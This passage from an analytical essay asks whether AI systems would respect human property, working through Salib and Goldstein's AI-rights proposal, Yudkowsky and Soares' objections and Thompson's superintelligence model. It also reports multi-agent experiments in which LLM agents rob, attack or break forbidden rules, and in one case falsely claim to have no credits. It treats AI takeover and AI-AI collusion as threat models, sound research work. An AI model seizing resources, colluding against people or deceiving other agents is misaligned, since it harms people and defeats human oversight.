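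In the model, each exchange gives each side 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 available from a one-sided attack. This assumes that distant gains are worth as much as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just require more exchanges, but more exchanges may never be enough. If each is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The total can exceed 5,000 only if the decline is less than 0.06 per cent per exchange. The exact figures are arbitrary, but both sides must expect trade to stay valuable for a very long time.

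Contracts also leave mutual attack possible, because a side that expects an attack should attack as well. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 to each side, trading is better than attacking only when the chance that the other side attacks is below about 9 per cent. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AI systems rights early, before the systems are dangerous, as a sacrifice that shows people intend to cooperate.

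Salib and Goldstein concede that rights cannot help if the gap in power is too large. An AI system that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, and that gained little from trade, would have no reason to cooperate. If the first systems considered for rights are already that strong, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." But they think a system would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore the damage from a war, including deliberate damage by people. They suggest, among other things, a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would raise K without making people any better at fighting, provided the AI systems could not disable the mechanism first.

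Rights might also let a moderately strong system acquire enough wealth to become overwhelmingly strong. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AI systems comprehensive privacy and the freedom to copy themselves without limit.

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on people having something that AI systems want to buy. Assadi's argument could apply to people who produce nothing, but only if there are many AI systems and they cannot fully trust one another.

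### Dodos, hens and a city of mice

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that AI systems might respect one another's property without counting people as owners. They also think one AI system may come to dominate the rest, or several may build a joint successor, but the objection holds even if many separate systems remain.

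People did not respect the property of dodos or, until relatively recently, that of people from other cultures. Nobody considers a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. Two AI systems could likewise agree on what belongs to each of them without accepting that people own most of the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all AI systems to prefer such an agreement to pretending that slow and much less intelligent creatures control almost everything.

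AI systems may also have ways of building trust that people cannot use. They might inspect each other's minds for plans to steal, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a new system to represent them. People would not be skilled enough to tell whether such a system would cheat them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a world that people own, but AI systems could take, to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the right to make all the big decisions. They would not try to predict when or how the city's human inhabitants would take over, but they would expect it to happen because the mice could not enforce the law.

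Assadi thinks these comparisons leave out what makes a property system work. Animals cannot understand an offer or keep a bargain. If ants could do both, people could pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example Assadi takes from Katja Grace. People can trade and keep agreements. If AI systems gain rights early, they will share courts, companies and debts with people before they become much stronger. On this view, people would be much more like the ice cream seller than the hen.

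Conquerors have also taken less than the objection suggests. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands until after British rule in India ended. Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited the conquerors. The settlers there had far more advanced technology, shared no legal system with the Tasmanians and found no authorities to negotiate with.

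These examples show that conquered people do not always lose everything, but the surviving royal families were useful to their conquerors. Assadi explains that the Spanish kept the Aztec royals to make Mexico easier to run. AI systems that did not need people would have no such reason to spare them.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi's side. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a system of government similar to the American one, but President Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars became more costly. That may be right, but the distrust and resistance came from other Native Americans, and white farmers had little reason to think their own land would be taken next.

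Filan used animals to test whether the fear of being next leads the strong to spare the weak. People could spare pigs to set an example for AI systems that may one day have power over people, but they still kill pigs. Assadi replied that this idea has never occurred to most people, whereas AI systems will know that stronger successors are coming. Pigs also do not follow a rule against killing, so sparing them would not be mutual. The lack of mutual restraint is a real difference between pigs and people. The point about awareness is weaker because, by Filan's account, most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians, although they have thought about stronger successors more than almost anyone.

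### Whether a property rule can narrow without collapsing

The hawk-dove game does not settle this dispute, because any difference that everyone can see can support a convention. "Respect all owners" and "respect AI owners only" can both be stable. An AI system that is certain to beat a human owner should leave the property alone if the other systems would impose a penalty greater than V, the property's value. It should take the property if the others follow the narrower rule and would not punish it. Existing law already establishes the broader rule, so a single system that broke it would face all the others.

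That head start is less useful against AI systems that can change their rule together. Suppose that 100 equal systems own 9 each and people own 100 in total. If the systems divide the human property equally and nothing else changes, each ends up with 10. Even if half the systems later robbed the other half, each would have an even chance of ending with 20 or nothing, which is still 10 on average. On average, the systems end up with less than they started with only if the seizures and the insecurity destroy more than 10 per cent of all wealth, the share that people owned.

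That share helps explain why the two sides' examples support different conclusions. If people own 90 per cent of all wealth, taking it is profitable unless doing so destroys more than 90 per cent of the total. If they own 1 per cent, destroying more than 1 per cent of the total makes taking it unprofitable. In the city of mice, the weak own most of the property, while Alaskans own little of America's. Assadi expects AI systems to own most property eventually, so people's position would become more like that of Alaskans. People would be in most danger if AI systems became able to take everything while people still owned most of it.

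The average gain matters less to a system that knows it is weaker than the rest. In this example, a weak system that would get nothing from later seizures should oppose the first seizure if it thinks its chance of being next is above 10 per cent.

How safe an AI system expects to be depends on which rule it thinks the other AI systems are following. Taking human property would fit a rule that only AI systems can own things, that only productive owners count, or that the strong take from the weak. An obsolete AI system would be safe only under a rule that protects all AI systems. Even if the others all intended to follow that rule, they might have trouble proving that they did.

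*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson's claim, explains when others might accept one seizure as a special case. Normally, a successful attack on one minority makes the next attack easier to organise, which gives many members of the majority a reason to oppose the first. A clear dividing line weakens that reason by providing an obvious place to stop. It also makes people more willing to join the attack, because they expect everyone on their side to do the same. The essay therefore recommends blurring the line with many kinds of robots and human-robot combinations, and warns against different laws for robots and people.

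That warning also applies to the safeguards that Salib and Goldstein propose. Special duties and severe penalties for AI systems might stop them from becoming overwhelmingly strong, but would also put a distinction between AI systems and people into law.

History has examples of seizures that damaged trade more widely and of seizures that left other owners' claims intact. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition imprisoned merchants it suspected of being secret Jews and took everything they owned. It was hard to predict whom it would accuse next, and a prisoner's lenders could not recover their money, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones. In California, by contrast, miners drove out many foreigners while the camps went on recognising their own members' claims. It is probably easier to tell a person from an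 AI system than to detect a merchant's secret religion, so California seems the closer parallel.

Mixed ownership could make the loss harder to confine to humans, as it did for Portuguese lenders. An AI system that would gain 1 from the division of human property, but has lent 2 to people who could then never repay it, should oppose the seizure. But AI systems could agree to repay one another's loans out of the human property before dividing the rest, and share registers already record who owns what. Mixed ownership therefore protects people only if it is hard to untangle. Owners who are hard to classify as human or AI, such as digital copies of human minds, might make the two groups harder to separate, because they could not be sure whether their own property would be seized.

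Differences in strength give weaker AI systems a reason to defend human property, but the strongest have less to fear. Filan imagined a workforce of 60 per cent top systems and 40 per cent weaker ones. If seizing human property were worth 100 to the top systems, and they profited by 40 a year from the weaker systems' work, a strike by the weaker systems would have to last more than two and a half years to outweigh the gain from the seizure.

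The strongest systems could also buy the weaker ones' support with a share of the human property, much as Poland's neighbours divided its land. Filan suggested that they could instead destroy the weaker systems and use those systems' computers to run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker systems might wreck the computers first. The strongest would also have to build replacements for the systems they destroyed if some work always suits small and simple systems.

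The rule could also fail without anyone planning it. Filan suggested that each AI system might have a 0.5 per cent chance of taking some human property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 200 systems acted independently, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would take something. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AI systems might police one another to protect the property system, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

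Much therefore depends on how well AI systems can reassure one another. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI systems could inspect each other's minds, a group of them could take human property and prove to the others that it meant to stop there. The others would then have little to fear, and people would lose the protection Assadi's argument relies on. Assadi thinks such proof would be difficult because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Researchers are trying to develop tools for inspecting AI systems so that people can trust them, but the same tools might help AI systems trust one another while they take people's property.

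## When an all-powerful taker would hold back: an economic model and tests with AI agents

Under Assadi's argument, people are protected only if AI systems have reason to fear one another. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers a superintelligence that is far stronger than any human government, gives no weight to human welfare and can take whatever people own. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that it might still leave people something, because those who have lost everything produce less for it to take later. In this model, the outside cost K that protects people is the future output the taker would lose.

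Thompson's example is a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which needs zinc that people own. In the simplest version, governments can punish it for stealing. But people will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If the stolen zinc is worth 5 to them and they would lose 8 by punishing the theft, they will let it go. The superintelligence could therefore take small amounts without being punished, much as states have seized small islands. Thompson then assumes that punishment no longer works, and asks what happens if people can move away, if they are trapped, and if the superintelligence has only one chance to take from them.

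### Taking less now to take more later

Whether people can move or not, the superintelligence faces the same calculation. It depends on four quantities:

- S is what it gains in one year by taking everything.
- T is what it gains each year by taking only part, so that people stay and keep working.
- s is what it gains in each later year once it has taken everything.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth to it today. A patient taker has a δ close to 1.

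Thompson assumes that S is greater than T and T is greater than s. Taking part every year is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Taking everything at once is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The superintelligence therefore does at least as well by holding back if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose people produce 100 a year as long as they can keep 60 of it, and only 10 a year once they have been robbed. Then S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, so the superintelligence holds back only if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At δ = 0.95, taking 40 a year is worth 800 and taking everything is worth 290. At δ = 0.5, the figures are 80 and 110, so the superintelligence takes everything.

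People can move if several equally strong superintelligences each control a different area. If the local one takes everything, people shift part of their zinc production to a rival's area. This helps them only if the rival takes less, which Thompson suggests it might do because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent. People must also be able to bring their livelihood with them. They could carry away skills or tools, much as the macaques could run off with a tube of raisins, but not land or a mine.

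Rivals might attract people by taking less, but the less a superintelligence takes each year, the more tempting it is to take everything. If competition pushed T down from 40 to 20 in the example, δ would have to be at least 0.89 for it to hold back. At T = 10, no amount of patience would be enough.

If people are trapped, the superintelligence is like a ruler who expects to govern for a long time and taxes lightly enough that people keep working. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who called it an "encompassing interest". A superintelligence might commit itself to a fixed tax so that people would invest more. However, Thompson accepts that the same reasoning could lead it to enslave people and give them only the food, healthcare and education that kept them productive. Its self-interest therefore protects people's ability to work, but not necessarily their property.

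Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on the return it can earn by investing what it takes. If it can double its resources in a year, 100 today is worth as much as 200 next year, so δ is 0.5. In the example, it should take everything if it can earn more than 50 per cent a year.

### Payment in advance

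A superintelligence with only one chance to take from people has no reason to preserve their future output. If they produce a lot of zinc, the superintelligence will take it all. Thompson argues that people should therefore produce only enough to live on and offer to make more if the superintelligence pays in advance.

Suppose the superintelligence gains E by trading and I by ignoring people and doing something else. Let β be the value today of a gain of 1 when the zinc arrives. The superintelligence pays in advance if βE is at least I. If E is 40 and I is 30, β must be at least 0.75 for it to do so. People deliver the zinc because otherwise the superintelligence would take what little they have.

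This arrangement is fragile. A superintelligence that can take anything could collect the zinc and then take back whatever people had not yet spent. It might also force them to work, so they could not withhold their output. The result also depends on a change in Thompson's assumptions. In the other two cases, the superintelligence gains more by robbing people who produce little than by trading with them. Here it gains more by trading, because robbing them uses energy and attention that it could put to better use. If it still gained more by robbing them, it would not pay in advance.

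| Situation | Outcome if the superintelligence is patient | Outcome if it is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| People can move | It takes 40 a year and they keep 60 | It takes everything once, and they move to a rival that takes less |
| People are trapped | It takes 40 a year and they keep 60 | It takes everything every year |
| It has only one chance to take | It pays in advance for what they make | They produce just enough to live on, and it ignores them |

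The model's payoffs do not support Thompson's claim that human welfare gets worse with each case, from effective punishment to free movement, captivity, and finally a superintelligence with no long-term stake. Trapped people lose no more to a patient superintelligence than mobile people do. People who receive payment in advance get the highest payoff in the model, the same as when governments can punish theft.

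### When human work is worth very little

Thompson's three cases all assume that people produce something the superintelligence values. The condition for δ doesn't show how much the superintelligence's restraint depends on this assumption. If the value of human output falls from 100 to 1, and S, T and s fall in proportion, δ must still be at least 0.67. But the superintelligence now gains only 0.4 a year by holding back, and it might gain more by using people's property itself.

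Suppose the taker could use people's land and power supply to produce something worth A each year, and that people can produce nothing without them. Even ignoring the zinc it would seize at the start, the taker does better to take the land and power if A is greater than T. When people produce 100 a year, they are safe only if A is below 40. When they produce 10, A must be below 4, and when they produce nothing of value, any use for their land is enough reason to take it. The taker's patience does not protect people, because the land is also useful every year.

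Human output would stop protecting people in the other cases too. Rivals would have no reason to compete for people whose work was worthless to them. As E approaches zero, βE falls below I no matter how patient the superintelligence is, so it stops paying in advance.

Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence were better than people at everything, it might leave them to produce zinc while it worked on interstellar engineering. This gives it a good reason to use human labour if people can live on resources that have no better use. But if a person's work is worth 3 to the superintelligence, and the land and energy that keep the person alive could run machines whose work is worth 5, the superintelligence gains by replacing the person.

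Thompson also considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. The greater the harm, the more reason people would have to pay it to stop, but they may have nothing it wants. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a superintelligence that is impatient and that people can neither punish nor escape. But even a very patient superintelligence may take everything if human work is worth less than the resources that work uses.

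### Whether competition favours systems that take

In Thompson's model, rivalry protects people because AI systems compete for what people produce. Other writers fear that competition will favour systems that take more. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that people will copy whichever systems seem most successful, including those that use harmful or illegal methods without being caught. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds that the conditions for natural selection already exist, since many developers make systems with different features and competition determines which become common.

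In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) regard training as the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. They think interaction with other adaptive agents could add to this pressure, especially where agents need to cooperate or compete. So whether selection favours taking depends on what an agent gains and loses by it.

A small growth model, not taken from any of these papers, shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that AI systems that respect human property increase their resources by 20 per cent each period, while systems that take from people increase theirs by 30 per cent. If nobody punishes the takers and they start with 1 per cent of all AI resources, they will have half after about 57 periods.

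Now suppose that others catch a taker with probability c in each period and confiscate a share L of its resources. On average, takers' resources grow by a factor of 1.3(1 − cL), compared with 1.2 for the rest. Takers fall behind only if cL is greater than 0.1/1.3, or about 7.7 per cent.

| Chance of catching a taker in each period | Share of its resources it must lose |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 15% |
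| 25% | More than 31% |
| 10% | More than 77% |
| 5% | Even losing everything is not enough |

The penalty may also weaken as takers spread, because fewer systems are left to enforce it. Suppose that a taker loses 30 per cent of its resources when caught, and that the chance of catching it is 50 per cent when respectful systems own nearly everything. Suppose also that this chance falls in proportion to the respectful systems' share. Under these assumptions, a few takers would lose ground, but a bloc large enough to leave respectful systems with less than about 51 per cent of AI resources would gain it.

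Thompson's effect works in the opposite direction. If people choose to do business with systems that respect their property, those systems grow faster. They outgrow the takers even without any penalty if this adds 12 percentage points to their growth, but the takers win if it adds only 2. Rivalry therefore protects people while their work adds more to an AI system's growth than their property would, and endangers them once it adds less. Taking also stops benefiting a system once people have lost everything.

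The benefits of restraint may also come too late. In the zinc example, suppose two superintelligences each take from their own population and can invest at 20 per cent a year. The one that takes 40 a year overtakes the one that took everything only in the fourth year. If the one that took everything can use its early lead to overpower the other, it never suffers the long-run loss from having taken too much. A system that expects to be overpowered has little future to protect, like Grafen's desperados.

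Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated selection among AI assistants. They asked three inexpensive language models to write strategies for games in which each player can gain at the group's expense, and told them to be either selfish or collective. They then simulated 2,000 generations of 512 users, who tended to copy whoever earned more. In the table, welfare ranges from 0 per cent at the worst possible total payoff to 100 per cent at the best.

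| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups did better, probably because some happened to contain only collective players, and these groups earned more. The players were anonymous and could not punish one another, so the results fit the growth model without penalties. But selfish players in these games contributed too little or harvested too much, rather than robbing anyone.

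The starting mixture can matter as well. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) studied strategies that language models wrote for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one example, a population of eight aggressive players and two cooperative ones became entirely aggressive after 29 iterations. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested games in which each player is a program that the others can read. In one game, agents that aimed to maximise their own payoff took over the population from most starting mixtures, so readable code did not prevent self-interested strategies from spreading.

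### Experiments in which agents can rob one another

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which nine agents run by GPT-3.5 started with some land and food and could farm, trade or rob one another. A victim could resist or submit permanently to the robber in return for protection. Over 85 runs, robberies averaged 39 per cent of actions before all the agents had submitted to a single ruler, and about 4 per cent afterwards.

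This peace did not make weak agents' property secure, because subordinates could not refuse when a superior robbed them. Dai and colleagues also kept the agents close in strength so that one would not dominate too early. By their formula, an agent whose strength was 0.4 above its opponent's, twice the standard deviation they used, would win only about 60 per cent of fights.

Agents that don't use language can also learn to guard against theft. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that learned by trial and error to forage and trade around a campfire. They could stop their usual partner from cheating them, but some were much less able to stop a third party.

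Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. Each agent lost energy at every step and died if it ran out. It could share energy with the other agent, or attack to kill it and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 per cent, while the other five models, including both Claude models, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

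The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model, so small differences mean little. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. The agents started with equal energy and could attack each other, so some attacks may have been pre-emptive.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied theft over a longer period. The researchers ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents could steal computing credits, punch one another and set fire to buildings, although the rules forbade all three. They could also die if they ran out of energy. Four towns used a single model and the fifth used a mixture.

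| Model | Forbidden acts as a share of actions, alone | In the mixed town | Survivors when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |

Two Gemini agents committed 20 of the 24 thefts in the mixed town. Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often there as in the town with only Grok agents, so a system's behaviour may depend on its neighbours as well as its training. But each town was run only once, and newer models have since surpassed the cheap versions used.

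A test that counts only thefts would miss other ways agents found to get credits. In the all-Claude town, which had no thefts, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none. Asking language models who owns what is not enough either. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' judgements of disputed ownership broadly resemble people's, but it did not test whether the models respect ownership when they could gain by taking.

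None of these experiments pairs a strong taker with a weak owner. The closest is in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, which adapts Cox and colleagues' shared-pool experiment to language models. In each of up to 12 rounds, three weaker agents can each take up to 30 from a pool of at most 120, and the king can then take any amount of the rest. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to 120. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains.

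The king has the kind of long-term interest that Thompson describes. Suppose the weaker agents together take 27 from a full pool, which leaves 93. A king that takes everything earns 31 and ends the game. A king that takes 33 earns 26 and leaves 60, which doubles to refill the pool. If it does this for 11 rounds and then takes everything in the final round, it earns 317 in total.

Most models still failed to keep the pool going when one agent was king. GPT-4o kept it going for all 12 rounds in all five runs and o3 in two, but the other four models in the main comparison never did. When all four agents had equal powers, five of the six models kept it going for all 12 rounds in every run. As king, GPT-4o-mini took an average of 96 per cent of what was left, and its pool collapsed in the first round. All six models could do the necessary arithmetic, scoring at least 92 per cent on questions about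 whether sustainable harvesting yields more over several rounds. A taker may therefore fail to hold back even when restraint would serve its own interest, though the weaker agents' harvests may also have contributed to the collapses.

More runs lasted all 12 rounds when the strongest agent's power was limited. Across eleven models, the share of runs that lasted fell by 73 per cent with a king, but by 35 per cent when the dominant agent moved last and could take no more than 30. In the example runs of GPT-4o and o3 that lasted, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the final one, when it had no future harvest to protect.
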